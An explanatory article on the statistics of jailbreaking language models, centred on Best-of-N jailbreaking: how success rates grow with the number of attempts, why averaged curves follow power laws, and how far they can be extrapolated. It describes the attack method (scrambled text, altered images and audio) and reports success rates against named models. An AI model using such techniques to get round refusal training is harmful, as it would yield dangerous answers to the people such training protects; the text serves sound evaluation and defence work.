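# How jailbreak success grows with the number of attempts, and how far the curve can be extrapolated

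## Attempts, success rates and budgets

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give a harmful answer despite this training. The usual measure of a model's resistance is the share of harmful requests that an attacker can get answered this way, which depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. Models pick their words partly at random, so an input that drew a refusal can draw an answer the next time, and the attacker can also change the wording between attempts.

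The success rate rises along a smooth curve as the number of tries grows. Researchers have often described this curve with a power law, a simple formula explained below, and used it to predict success rates for untested numbers of tries. Such predictions are useful because a tester can make perhaps a hundred or a thousand tries on each request, while some attackers can make far more. It is harder to judge whether the predictions are reliable, especially when a test recorded no successes and somebody has to decide what that means for an attacker who can make a hundred times as many tries.

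### What a success rate counts

A *request* is one harmful question or task in a test set. For example, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The attacker may put the same request to the model in many forms. An *attempt* is one such form, together with one response to it and one verdict on that response.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, break an attempt into three steps: an attacker writes a version of the request, the model responds, and a judge scores the response 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. Chance can enter at each step, and they treat the whole chain as one toss of a weighted coin that lands on 1 with probability p, the *per-attempt success probability*. Each combination of request, attack method, model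 and judge has its own p.

The *judge* is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as harmful, and the choice of judge can change the measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from Meta, 100 times each with identical wording. One judge searched the responses for stock refusal phrases and counted all 50 requests as successful jailbreaks. Another judge, a language model applying written rules about how specific and convincing an answer is, counted 25. Some of the responses contained no refusal but were incoherent. A language-model judge can also label the same response harmful one time and harmless the next. For this reason, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, count a jailbreak only if it receives k harmful verdicts in a row. Their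 success rate falls as k grows, whereas it rises under the convention below, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

An attacker's *budget*, N, is the number of attempts available for one request. The attack success rate at that budget, written ASR@N, is the expected share of requests that the attacker breaks at least once in N attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed, when it is the share of the attacker's goals that are achieved. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts on each of 50 requests, and 25 of the requests yield exactly one harmful answer each and the rest yield none. Only 0.5% of the 5,000 attempts succeeded, but the observed ASR@100 is 50%.

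*Survival* is 1 − ASR@N, the expected share of requests for which all N attempts fail. The term comes from medical statistics, and *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies methods from that field to the number of attack strategies an AI agent resists before its first jailbreak.

A tester can use one set of attempts per request to estimate results for many values of N. If the tester has recorded G attempts on a request, H of them successful, the survival at N, meaning the chance that N attempts drawn at random from the record all fail, is C(G − H, N) / C(G, N), where C(G, N) is the number of ways to choose N items out of G. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses this formula with G = 10,000. If ten attempts in such a record succeed, survival at N = 1,000 is about 35%. Averaging over the requests gives the survival of the whole test set. N cannot exceed G, so any figure for a larger budget is an extrapolation.

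### Repeating an attempt on one request

Take one request with a fixed p, and suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not alter the odds of another. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)^2, N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

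If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (p = 0.001), a hundred attempts have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one success, a thousand have a 63.2% chance, and ten thousand have a 99.995% chance. At first the chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, because two successes rarely fall in the same small batch. It passes 50% at 693 attempts. Once N is several times 1/p, it is rare for all N attempts to fail.

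This arithmetic undermines at least one published comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for another, and found that it had sampled 392 responses per request for the first method but only one for the second. At p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 98%. The first method may still be better, but we can't conclude that from the two reported success rates.

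The assumptions of a fixed p and independent attempts can both fail. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-copies of one prompt, separately drawn variations and attacks that adapt along the way produce different curves.

### What a single attempt leaves out

Attackers can automate jailbreak attempts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of two Anthropic models in which software generated hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful requests. Few defenders facing an attacker with such tools need to know the success rate at N = 1.

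The success rate on one attempt is also a poor predictor of the rate on many. Best-of-N jailbreaking is an attack that sends randomly altered copies of a request until one succeeds or the budget runs out. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), it succeeded against a Llama model on 11.3% of requests with one attempt and on 89.0% with a hundred. Another attack in the same test rose from 49.9% to 95.0%, so the gap between the two shrank from almost 39 percentage points to 6. The order can also reverse. Feng and colleagues found that an attack of the Best-of-N kind trailed a rival against GPT-4.1-mini at N = 1 but had overtaken it by N = 15. Hughes and colleagues, whose experiments made the subject prominent, got harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 0.6% of requests by asking once in plain words, and on 78% with 10,000 altered copies.

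ASR@1 is only the average of p over the requests, and very different collections of p can have the same average. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, uses the chance of a break within one attempt as its headline figure for chemical misuse. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, this is 1.4%. If every request in the test had p = 0.014, a hundred independent attempts would break about 76% of the requests, and a thousand would break practically all of them. If instead 1.4% of the requests succeeded every time and the rest never did, the success rate would stay at 1.4% however many attempts were made. The truth presumably lies somewhere between these two cases, but we can't tell where from the headline figure alone.

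Chouldechova and colleagues produced a milder version of this effect by varying the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is, on two Llama 2 chat models. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the success rate over 49 attempts rose with the temperature. Although the single-attempt average stayed flat, many requests had become harder to break, and others had moved from a p of practically zero to a small positive p, which is enough for an attack to succeed if it is repeated enough times.

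Some developers now publish success rates for several attempt budgets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 does so for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, but the statistics are the same. Attacks on the older Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 0.4% after one attempt, 3.6% after ten and 4.8% after fifteen. If every target had p = 0.004 and the attempts were independent, the formula would give 5.8% at fifteen. Large differences in difficulty between targets would produce a shortfall like this, although dependence between attempts could too.

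### Power laws and exponentials on logarithmic axes

A logarithmic axis spaces numbers by ratio, so the distance from 10 to 100 equals the distance from 100 to 1,000. Plots of success against budget usually use logarithmic scales on both axes, because budgets range from one attempt to thousands and the quantity on the vertical axis can also shrink by a large factor.

A power law has the form y = aN^(−b). Taking logarithms gives log y = log a − b log N, a straight line with slope −b. The *exponent* b sets how fast the curve falls. With b = 0.3, every tenfold increase in the budget N roughly halves y, whether from 1 to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

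The survival of a single request, (1 − p)^N, is exponential, unlike a power law, so each additional attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining survival. On two logarithmic axes, the curve starts almost flat, bends near N = 1/p and then falls more and more steeply. If only the vertical axis is logarithmic, the exponential is a straight line and the power law is a curve. The two columns below give survival under a made-up power law and for one request with p = 0.001.

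| Budget N | Power law with a = 0.8, b = 0.3 | One request with p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 20% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 0.005% |

At a hundred attempts, the single request looks far safer than the power law, but by ten thousand the probability that every attempt has failed is about a thousand times smaller for the single request than under the power law.

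Papers also differ in what they put on the vertical axis. Hughes and colleagues plot −log(ASR@N), while Feng and colleagues derive their law for survival (1 − ASR). The two quantities are nearly equal when ASR is high. At an ASR of 90%, −log(ASR) is 0.105 in natural logarithms and survival is 0.100. At an ASR of 10%, they are 2.3 and 0.9, so at small budgets, where ASR is low, a line that is straight in one plot may be curved in the other.

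Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, plotted the data from Hughes and colleagues separately for each request. For each request, −log(ASR) fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for repeated attempts predicts. Averaged over the requests, it fell as a power law for most of the models. Because averaging changes the shape of the curve, a claim about the average can be quite wrong about any single request.

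### Three questions about the same budget

People use a success rate at budget N to answer three questions that are easy to confuse. What share of the requests in a test set will an attacker get the model to answer, on average? Will the attacker succeed on one particular request? Can anyone guarantee that no attacker with N attempts will get any harmful answer?

The fitted curves describe the average share. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values apply only to the chosen requests under the chosen attack, model and judge, and that changing the requests may change both the values and every prediction made from them.

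The chance of breaking a particular request depends on that request's own per-attempt success probability, p. Suppose a curve puts ASR@1,000 at 90%. A request with a p of one in a million has only a 0.1% chance of breaking within a thousand attempts, while a request with p = 0.01 is almost certain to break. The 90% can therefore be correct for the test set but wrong for both requests. Someone worried about one specific weapon, rather than HarmBench in general, needs the probability for that request and cannot read it off the curve.

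A guarantee of safety would have to cover every request and every method of attack, including methods nobody has invented yet, whereas a curve averages over a fixed list of requests under one method. Nguyen and colleagues caution against treating a low score as a guarantee, but they also do not conclude from their repeated questioning that every possible request has a p above zero. One genuine success refutes a guarantee, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept that deliberate attacks by testers can serve as existence proofs of this kind even if they don't measure anything. But a run of failures, however long, only limits how large p can plausibly be for the attack the tester used.

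## The Best-of-N experiments and their fitted curve

The power-law description of jailbreaking comes largely from one set of experiments, which Hughes and colleagues posted as a preprint in December 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They tested 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the success rates below are historical. The measuring method and the formula have lasted better, and later work mostly builds on them or disputes them.

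### How the attack ran

The 159 HarmBench requests were all direct questions or instructions. GPT-4o graded the answers using a grading prompt. The run on each request ended at the first answer flagged as harmful, or after 10,000 altered copies for text and 7,200 for images and audio. People then checked the flagged answers.

The text alterations jumbled letters and capitals but left the request readable to a person. Models that accept images received the request as text in a picture, with random fonts, colours and positions. Models that accept speech received it as a recording, with random changes to speed, pitch, volume and background noise.

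No attempt influences the next, which makes this attack easier to analyze statistically. Hughes and colleagues found no significant link between the alterations in successful copies and the content of the request. When they gave the models lists of successful and failed copies to describe, the descriptions did not distinguish the two groups. Treating the attempts on one request as random draws from a single pool therefore seems reasonable, more so than for attacks that adapt to earlier results.

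A single run gives a jagged curve because the attempt on which each request first succeeds depends on chance. To smooth the curve, "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" samples attempts from each request's record without replacement until one succeeds, repeats this 100 times, and averages the results. Its ASR@100 is therefore an expected value over many possible orderings of the attempts.

This reshuffling probably makes the published curves somewhat too high at small budgets. A run stops at its first success, so a request that first succeeds at attempt 5,000 leaves a record of 4,999 failures and one success. A random draw of 100 attempts from that record includes the success 2% of the time. The request therefore raises ASR@100 slightly, whereas a plain count would add nothing because the first 100 attempts all failed. The survival formula given earlier, with G attempts and H successes, avoids this problem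 only because the tester fixes G in advance.

### Success rates up to 10,000 attempts

The table gives the average success rates with text for six of the models.

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
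| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% |

On the Claude and GPT models, more than half of the eventual successes came within the first hundred attempts. On the two Gemini models, most came later, so a test that stopped at a hundred would have missed more of what a patient attacker could achieve. The success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro was 11% after a hundred attempts but reached half by the end. The attack also succeeded on more than half of the requests against two systems with extra defences.

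At 7,200 attempts, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded on 56% of the requests with images and 87% with text. Audio attacks succeeded on between 59% of requests for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 87% for DiVA, a small open model. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more vulnerable to audio than to text, so a curve measured on one kind of input is a poor guide to another, even for the same model and requests.

Some requests took many attempts on nearly every model. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took, and for most pairs of models the rankings had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the number of attempts needed for a given request often varied by several powers of ten between runs, so a tester who knows that a request is among the hardest still can't predict how many attempts it will take.

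The abstract of the NeurIPS version by Hughes and colleagues gives the same headline success rates as the earlier version, 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It adds that the attack works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

### Resending the request unaltered

Repeating a request worked much better when the copies were altered. To check whether repetition alone could explain the attack's success, Hughes and colleagues sent the same requests 500 times each without alteration, at temperature 1, as in the main attack. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, altered copies got answers to 24% of the requests within 500 attempts. That was 3.5 times as many as the unaltered text, which implies a success rate of about 7% without alterations.

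The preprint gives inconsistent success rates for the other two models in this comparison. At 500 attempts, its main text gives 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while its cost table gives 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Sonnet. The text probably swaps the two models' labels, and it may also swap the gains reported beside them, 22-fold and 3.5-fold. For images, the text reports a 56% success rate for altered copies on Sonnet at 500 attempts, which can't be right if the rate was only 33% after 7,200. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion, since altered copies did much better than unaltered prompts in every comparison. For audio, altered recordings jailbroke GPT-4o on three times as many requests as the plain recording, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 4.75 times as many.

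On logarithmic axes, the line for altered copies also fell more steeply than the line for plain repetition, so each tenfold increase in attempts helped the attacker more. The exponent therefore depends on the attack as much as on the model, and a tester who only resends the same request will underestimate both the success rate and how fast it grows with more attempts.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the alterations work by adding variety to the model's outputs. Their tests at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, support this. Resending unaltered text at that setting barely raised the success rate on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Altered copies still worked at temperature 0, though their success rate was between 0.7 points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro) lower than at temperature 1. An altered copy that succeeded once usually failed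 when they sent it again, which also suggests that it succeeded by chance rather than because its wording was especially potent.

Plain repetition can still be enough against a weak model. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 100 identical attempts succeeded on half of the requests to Llama 2-7B, even under the stricter judge. They ran the model at the default temperature of a common program for running open models, without increasing the randomness to help the attack.

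### Fitting the line

The fit starts from the averaged success rates. For each budget N, Hughes and colleagues computed y = −log(ASR), using natural logarithms. An ASR of 41% gives y = 0.89, an ASR of 78% gives 0.25, and y reaches zero only when every request has broken. Plotted on two logarithmic axes, y against N looked roughly like a straight line, so they fitted one by linear regression:

log y = a′ − b log N

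They chose budgets at even spacing on the logarithmic axis. Otherwise the thousands of points between 1,000 and 10,000 would have swamped the few below 100. They also left out the first five points. Setting a = e^(a′) turns the line back into a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b), or equivalently ASR = exp(−aN^(−b))

The number a sets the success rate on the first attempt. At N = 1 the formula gives ASR = e^(−a), so a = 3 corresponds to a success rate of 5%.

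For any positive a and b, this formula approaches 100% as N grows, so it cannot describe a case where a fifth of the requests are unbreakable and success levels off at 80%. Hughes and colleagues write that the trends indicate the attack may eventually break any request, but that someone needs to confirm this at much larger budgets. That confirmation is necessary because the formula would approach 100% whether or not every request can be broken, and a good fit up to 10,000 attempts doesn't establish what happens beyond them.

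Within that range, the power law fit well for many models and all three kinds of input, with two sorts of exception. GPT-4o's curve bent slightly downwards, so the attack did better at large budgets than a power law predicts. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened out, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the manual check. Some runs had stopped at an answer that the judge labelled harmful but a person later reclassified as not harmful, and nobody resumed them. The apparent ceiling is an artefact of counting those requests as unbroken although they never received their full 10,000 attempts.

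They also describe b as consistent across many models, which differ mostly in a. For text, this seems to overstate the consistency. A line through the first and last columns of the table above gives exponents from 0.25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini. A hundredfold increase in the number of attempts divides −log(ASR) by about 3 when b = 0.25 and by almost 9 when b = 0.47. Feng and colleagues, looking across different attacks, models and judges, conclude that the slope varies substantially and is not known in advance.

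### Forecasting 10,000 attempts from 1,000

To test how well their formula predicts, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to only the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolated to the end of each run. For text, the forecasts differed from the measured ASR at 10,000 attempts by an average of 4.4 percentage points. At 7,200 attempts, the average error was 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio.

These errors are small if the question is whether a model's attack success rate will end up near 50% or near 90%, but they are larger relative to the change being forecast. The attack success rate on GPT-4o rose by about 14 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, and the forecast missed by 5.0 points. If the forecast was too low, as forecasts generally were for models that ended with high rates, it predicted that about 16% of requests would still fail after 10,000 attempts. The true figure was 11%, so the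 forecast would have overestimated the number of failed requests by almost half.

The forecasts were accurate for models with a low final ASR, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and too low for models with a higher one. Hughes and colleagues attribute part of the error to the reshuffling. If the first 1,000 attempts at a request all fail, every reshuffled ordering also contains only failures, and the request counts as unbreakable. Many such requests do break later, so the fitted curve is too flat.

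They tried to repair the forecasts by giving each unbroken request a small success probability, drawn at random from a range between the lowest probability estimated for any broken request and a value about 30 times lower. They tuned the width of this range on a separate run with GPT-4o-mini. The error fell from 5.0 points to 3.3 for GPT-4o text and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet text. But for images, the repaired forecasts for Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were 32 and 26 points too high, roughly double the true success rates. Many requests were very hard to break on those models, and the repair gave them success probabilities that were too high.

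This is the paper's most instructive result for anyone who wants to extrapolate. The same 1,000 attempts led to a forecast that was either about right or twice the correct value, depending on an assumption about the requests on which no attempt had yet succeeded. The data contained very little information about those requests beyond the fact that every attempt had failed.

The test also covered only a tenfold increase in the number of attempts. When *Escaping Alignment* fitted a power law to 100 attempts on small open models and extended it to 10,000, the predictions were very inaccurate.

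### A line through two points

The following example draws a line through the two Sonnet figures, 41% at a hundred attempts and 78% at ten thousand, to show what a longer extrapolation involves. The paper's own fit used many more points.

The values of −log(ASR) are 0.89 and 0.25, so multiplying the budget by 100 divided the quantity by about 3.6. This gives b = log 3.6 / log 100, or about 0.28. Working back from N = 100 to N = 1 gives a = 0.89 × 3.6, or about 3.2. The line is then

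ASR = exp(−3.2 N^(−0.28))

The calculated success rate at 1,000 attempts is about 62%, and the measured rate is 62.7%. Sonnet's curve was evidently close to straight over this range, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all three measured figures come from reshuffling the same record.

Extending the line to 1,000,000 attempts gives an ASR of about 93%. This assumes that −log(ASR) shrinks by another factor of 3.6 beyond 10,000 attempts, where there is no data. The 78% ASR at 10,000 attempts means that 124 of the 159 requests had been broken, leaving 35. The line implies that about 24 of those 35 would break by the millionth attempt.

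The forecast of 93% could be right. If a request has p = 0.00001, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 attempts will all fail, but almost no chance that a million will. If most of the 35 requests are like that, the forecast will be roughly right or even too low. If all of them have p = 0, the success rate will stay at 78% no matter how many attempts the attacker makes. The data are compatible with both possibilities. The forecast assumes that the mix of hard and very hard requests continues the pattern seen among the easier ones, that the model and the judge stay the same for a million attempts, and that the provider doesn't close the attacker's account.

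### Best-of-N on newer models

Hughes and colleagues posted the first follow-up in a comment under their announcement, reporting 69.2% success on o1-mini, an early reasoning model, after 3,000 attempts. They described its curve as similar to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the two-point line above puts at 71% after the same number of attempts. GPT-4o-mini was near 90% at that point, so training the model to reason seems to have helped, but not by much.

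Feng and colleagues ran the text version of the attack on GPT-4.1-mini, released in 2025. With 1,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 92.6% of the requests according to one judge and 88.6% according to another. In the original experiments, the success rate on GPT-4o-mini was 85.1% with the same number of attempts. Because the judges differ, this does not establish that the newer model was more vulnerable, but there is no sign of improvement. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rates under the same two judges were 97.6% and 88.0%, a gap of almost ten percentage points, which is larger than the average error of the original forecasts.

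He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave several attacks the same budget of 100 attempts on each of 200 HarmBench requests. Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5% of the requests against GPT-4o, reasonably close to the 49.4% in the original paper despite a different judge and a somewhat different set of requests. Against OpenAI's 2025 open-weight models, it succeeded on 92% for gpt-oss-20b and 71% for the larger gpt-oss-120b. Size made little difference in the Llama 3.1 family, where the success rate was 96% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 93% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The curve for the 8-billion-parameter model rose steeply, reaching 43.5% after five attempts.

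Other small models vary more. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, a hundred attempts per request broke 92% of the requests on Qwen2.5-7B but only 62% on Gemma-2-9B. About 4.3% of single attempts on Gemma succeeded. If all the requests had been equally easy to break, a hundred attempts at that rate would have broken nearly 99% of them.

For speech, *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the attack on ten open models. One altered the sound of a recording, much as the original experiments did, and succeeded on 22.3% of the requests on average. The other varied how the request was spoken, including its language, accent and emotion, and reached 45.8%. Both did better than the plain spoken request, which succeeded 7.1% of the time.

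There are far fewer results for the strongest closed models of 2026. He et al. report an average Best-of-N success rate of 7.0% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with up to 20 attempts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most resistant model in the original text experiments, reached 7.7% after 50. The newer models are clearly harder to break than GPT-4o was, but on this evidence they are not much more resistant than the best models of 2024.

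Extrapolating the 7.0% success rate to 10,000 attempts with the power law gives about 57% using the lowest exponent from the 2024 table and about 86% using the highest. If this attack cannot succeed on the remaining requests, the rate stays near 7%. Determining which figure is right would take a much longer run on the same models.

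## Why many exponential curves average to a power law

Survival falls exponentially with the number of attempts on each request, but the average across requests falls roughly as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as an apparent puzzle, because the average is made up entirely of exponential curves. They explain that requests differ enormously in difficulty. An attack soon breaks the easy ones, and after that the average falls only as fast as the hard ones break.

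### A test set with three levels of difficulty

Suppose a third of the requests in a test set have a per-attempt success probability p of 0.1, a third have 0.01 and a third have 0.001. The table gives the survival of each group and of the whole set.

| Budget N | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 96.3% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 74.8% |
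| 100 | under 0.01% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 42.4% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | under 0.01% | 36.8% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Each group's unbroken share falls to near zero once N is several times 1/p. Because this happens at a different N for each group, the average share takes much longer to fall than any one group's. The average p is 3.7% across all requests at the start, about 0.36% among those still unbroken after 100 attempts, and 0.1% among those still unbroken after 1,000. This average falls because the easy requests drop out, not because any request becomes harder, so the next attempt is less likely to break a request that remains.

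By 10,000 attempts, the average has collapsed too, because no request in the set is harder than p = 0.001. With a fourth group at p = 0.0001, the collapse would take about ten times as many attempts. Every real test set has a hardest request, and *Escaping Alignment* attributes some reported late departures from the power law to this.

The average in the table loses about 30 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the budget, so it isn't a power law even before it collapses. A power law loses a constant fraction each time, which requires each harder group to be smaller than the one before it. Suppose half the requests have p = 0.1, a quarter have 0.01, an eighth have 0.001, and so on without end. The average survival is then about 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. It halves with every tenfold increase, which is a power law with an exponent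 of about 0.3.

### Averaging over every value of p

Real requests don't come in neat groups, so the general calculation uses a density, f(p). The area under f between two values of p is the share of requests whose p lies between them. The average survival is

S(N) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

and ASR@N is 1 − S(N). When N is large, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np) for the small values of p that still matter. This factor is near 1 for requests with p far below 1/N and near 0 for those with p far above it. Survival after N attempts is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. After 10,000 attempts, the requests still standing are mostly those with p below 0.0001.

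Suppose the share of requests with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b. Substituting 1/N for x gives a survival proportional to N^(−b), which is a power law with exponent b. The exponent measures how quickly requests become rarer as p falls. With b = 0.3, half as many requests have p below 0.0001 as have p below 0.001.

A share proportional to x^b corresponds to a density proportional to p^(b−1). If b is less than 1, this density rises without limit as p approaches zero, although the area under it stays finite. If b = 1, the density is flat near zero, and if b is greater than 1, it falls to zero.

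The exact calculation takes one substitution. With f(p) = Cp^(b−1) near zero and u = Np,

∫ Cp^(b−1) e^(−Np) dp = C N^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) N^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Counting the requests with p below 1/N gives CN^(−b)/b instead. For exponents between 0 and 1, that simple count is never more than about 13% too high.

### The two theorems

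Schaeffer and colleagues prove a result in each direction. According to the first theorem, if f(p) equals Cp^(b−1) near zero, apart from terms that vanish faster, then for large N

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C Γ(b) N^(−b)

The shape of the distribution away from zero does not affect the exponent. For example, whether a test set has one cluster of easy requests or five, the curve will have the same slope after enough attempts.

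The second theorem is the converse. If −log(ASR@N) approaches AN^(−b) as N grows, then near zero

f(p) ≈ [A/Γ(b)] p^(b−1)

This requires that f be continuous near zero and not oscillate wildly there, and that no group of requests have p exactly equal to zero. Under these mild conditions, independent attempts with fixed probabilities produce a lasting power law only if the left tail has this shape.

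Many distributions have no such tail. If every request has the same p, average survival falls exponentially, just as it does for each request. It also falls exponentially, apart from a slowly changing factor, if p is uniform between a positive minimum and a maximum. If p is uniform from 0 to 1, average survival is exactly 1/(N + 1), so the exponent is 1. Schaeffer and colleagues also consider a density proportional to 1/p between two positive limits, which is the continuous version of the three equal groups above. This distribution has many hard requests but none with p below the lower limit, so survival eventually falls exponentially there too.

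Both theorems describe the limit as N grows without bound, which no experiment reaches. Over two or three powers of ten, a difficulty distribution with a different tail can produce a line that looks just as straight. *Escaping Alignment* accepts the averaging explanation as well established but finds a log-normal spread of difficulty, for which the exponent drifts slowly as N grows.

The condition about p = 0 matters in practice. In the attack results of *Depth, Not Breadth*, many requests never broke in 100 attempts. The success rates had two peaks, with some requests breaking on nearly every attempt and a long tail breaking rarely. A standard smooth distribution could not match this, so the paper's fit included a separate share of requests with p = 0. In such a model, survival levels off at that share.

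### The Beta distribution as a worked case

The standard smooth distribution for an unknown probability is the Beta distribution, which Feng and colleagues use for jailbreak success. It has two positive parameters, α and β, and its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β) is the constant that makes the total area 1. Near zero, the second factor is close to 1, leaving a density proportional to p^(α−1). The first theorem therefore predicts an exponent of α.

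The Beta distribution also allows an exact answer. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the power of (1 − p), so the integral is another Beta function:

S(N) = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

For large N, the last ratio is close to N^(−α), which gives

S(N) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

The parameter β affects the height of the line but not its slope. It also determines how many attempts it takes for the line to fit well. With α = 0.3 and β = 20, the average request breaks on about 1.5% of attempts. At N = 10, the approximate formula gives a survival of 122%, which is impossible, while the exact figure is 88%. At N = 100, the formula gives 61% and the exact figure is 58%, and at N = 1,000 they agree to within half a percentage point. The power law holds only once N is well above β, so a tester who fits a line to the first few dozen attempts may be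 fitting it before the law applies.

### Where survival and −log(ASR) part company

The averaging argument produces a power law in survival, but Hughes and colleagues fitted theirs to −log(ASR). The two are linked by the series

−log(1 − S) = S + S²/2 + S³/3 + …

When ASR is close to 1, S is small and the later terms hardly matter, so if one quantity follows a power law, the other does too. The theorems imply little about either quantity when ASR is low.

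This matters for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where about half the requests were still unbroken after ten thousand attempts. Between a hundred and ten thousand attempts, survival fell with an exponent of 0.12, compared with about 0.25 for −log(ASR). Survival also curved on logarithmic axes, with an exponent of 0.10 over the first tenfold increase in attempts and 0.15 over the second. The −log(ASR) curve was nearly straight, with exponents of 0.26 and 0.24. For GPT-4o-mini, where the success rate was far higher throughout, the exponents for the two quantities differed by less than 0.05.

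The theorems describe what happens once nearly every request has been jailbroken. On Gemini, half had not been, so the theorems do not explain why its line was straight. The straightness at lower success rates is an empirical regularity that depends on the whole distribution of p, and it is clearer on one vertical axis than on the other.

The same caution applies to a single request, whose −log(ASR) decays exponentially only once N exceeds 1/p by some margin. Before that, the success rate is roughly Np, so −log(ASR) falls by the same amount with each doubling of N.

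### Evidence from the harmful requests

The exponential curves for individual HarmBench requests, which appeared even for Llama 3 8B, are weaker confirmation than they seem. Schaeffer and colleagues computed them with the survival formula given earlier, C(G − H, N) / C(G, N), which uses only the number of attempts in a record and the number of successes. A record with several successes therefore gives a nearly exponential curve regardless of when they occurred. A record that ends with its only success gives a survival of 1 − N/G, which isn't exponential. Most of the Best-of-N runs were roughly of this second kind, because they stopped after an attempt succeeded. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this stopping rule, note that the attempts were sent in batches of 60, and say that "independent attempts" is not fully correct for these data.

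The better reason to expect exponential curves is that the attack's random alterations are independent, so p should stay about the same from one attempt to the next.

The distribution of p is a more informative test, because the arithmetic doesn't require it to have a power-law tail. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated p for each request and found that most models had a tail of about the right shape. They fitted the Kumaraswamy distribution, a relative of the Beta distribution that behaves the same way near zero. They had to add a parameter for the largest possible p, because even the easiest requests often had a p of only 0.01 or 0.1.

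They also fitted power laws directly to the averaged text results. We can convert each exponent into the fraction of hard requests that remain when the limit on p drops by a factor of ten.

| Model | Exponent b | Fraction remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.303 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.312 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 0.395 | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.492 | 32% |

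If the theory holds, Gemini 1.5 Pro had more very hard requests than GPT-4o-mini, and they thinned out more slowly. But for requests that never succeeded, the data provide little more than a count, and the shape of that part of the tail comes from the fitted distribution. Estimators built on this result must rely on that count.

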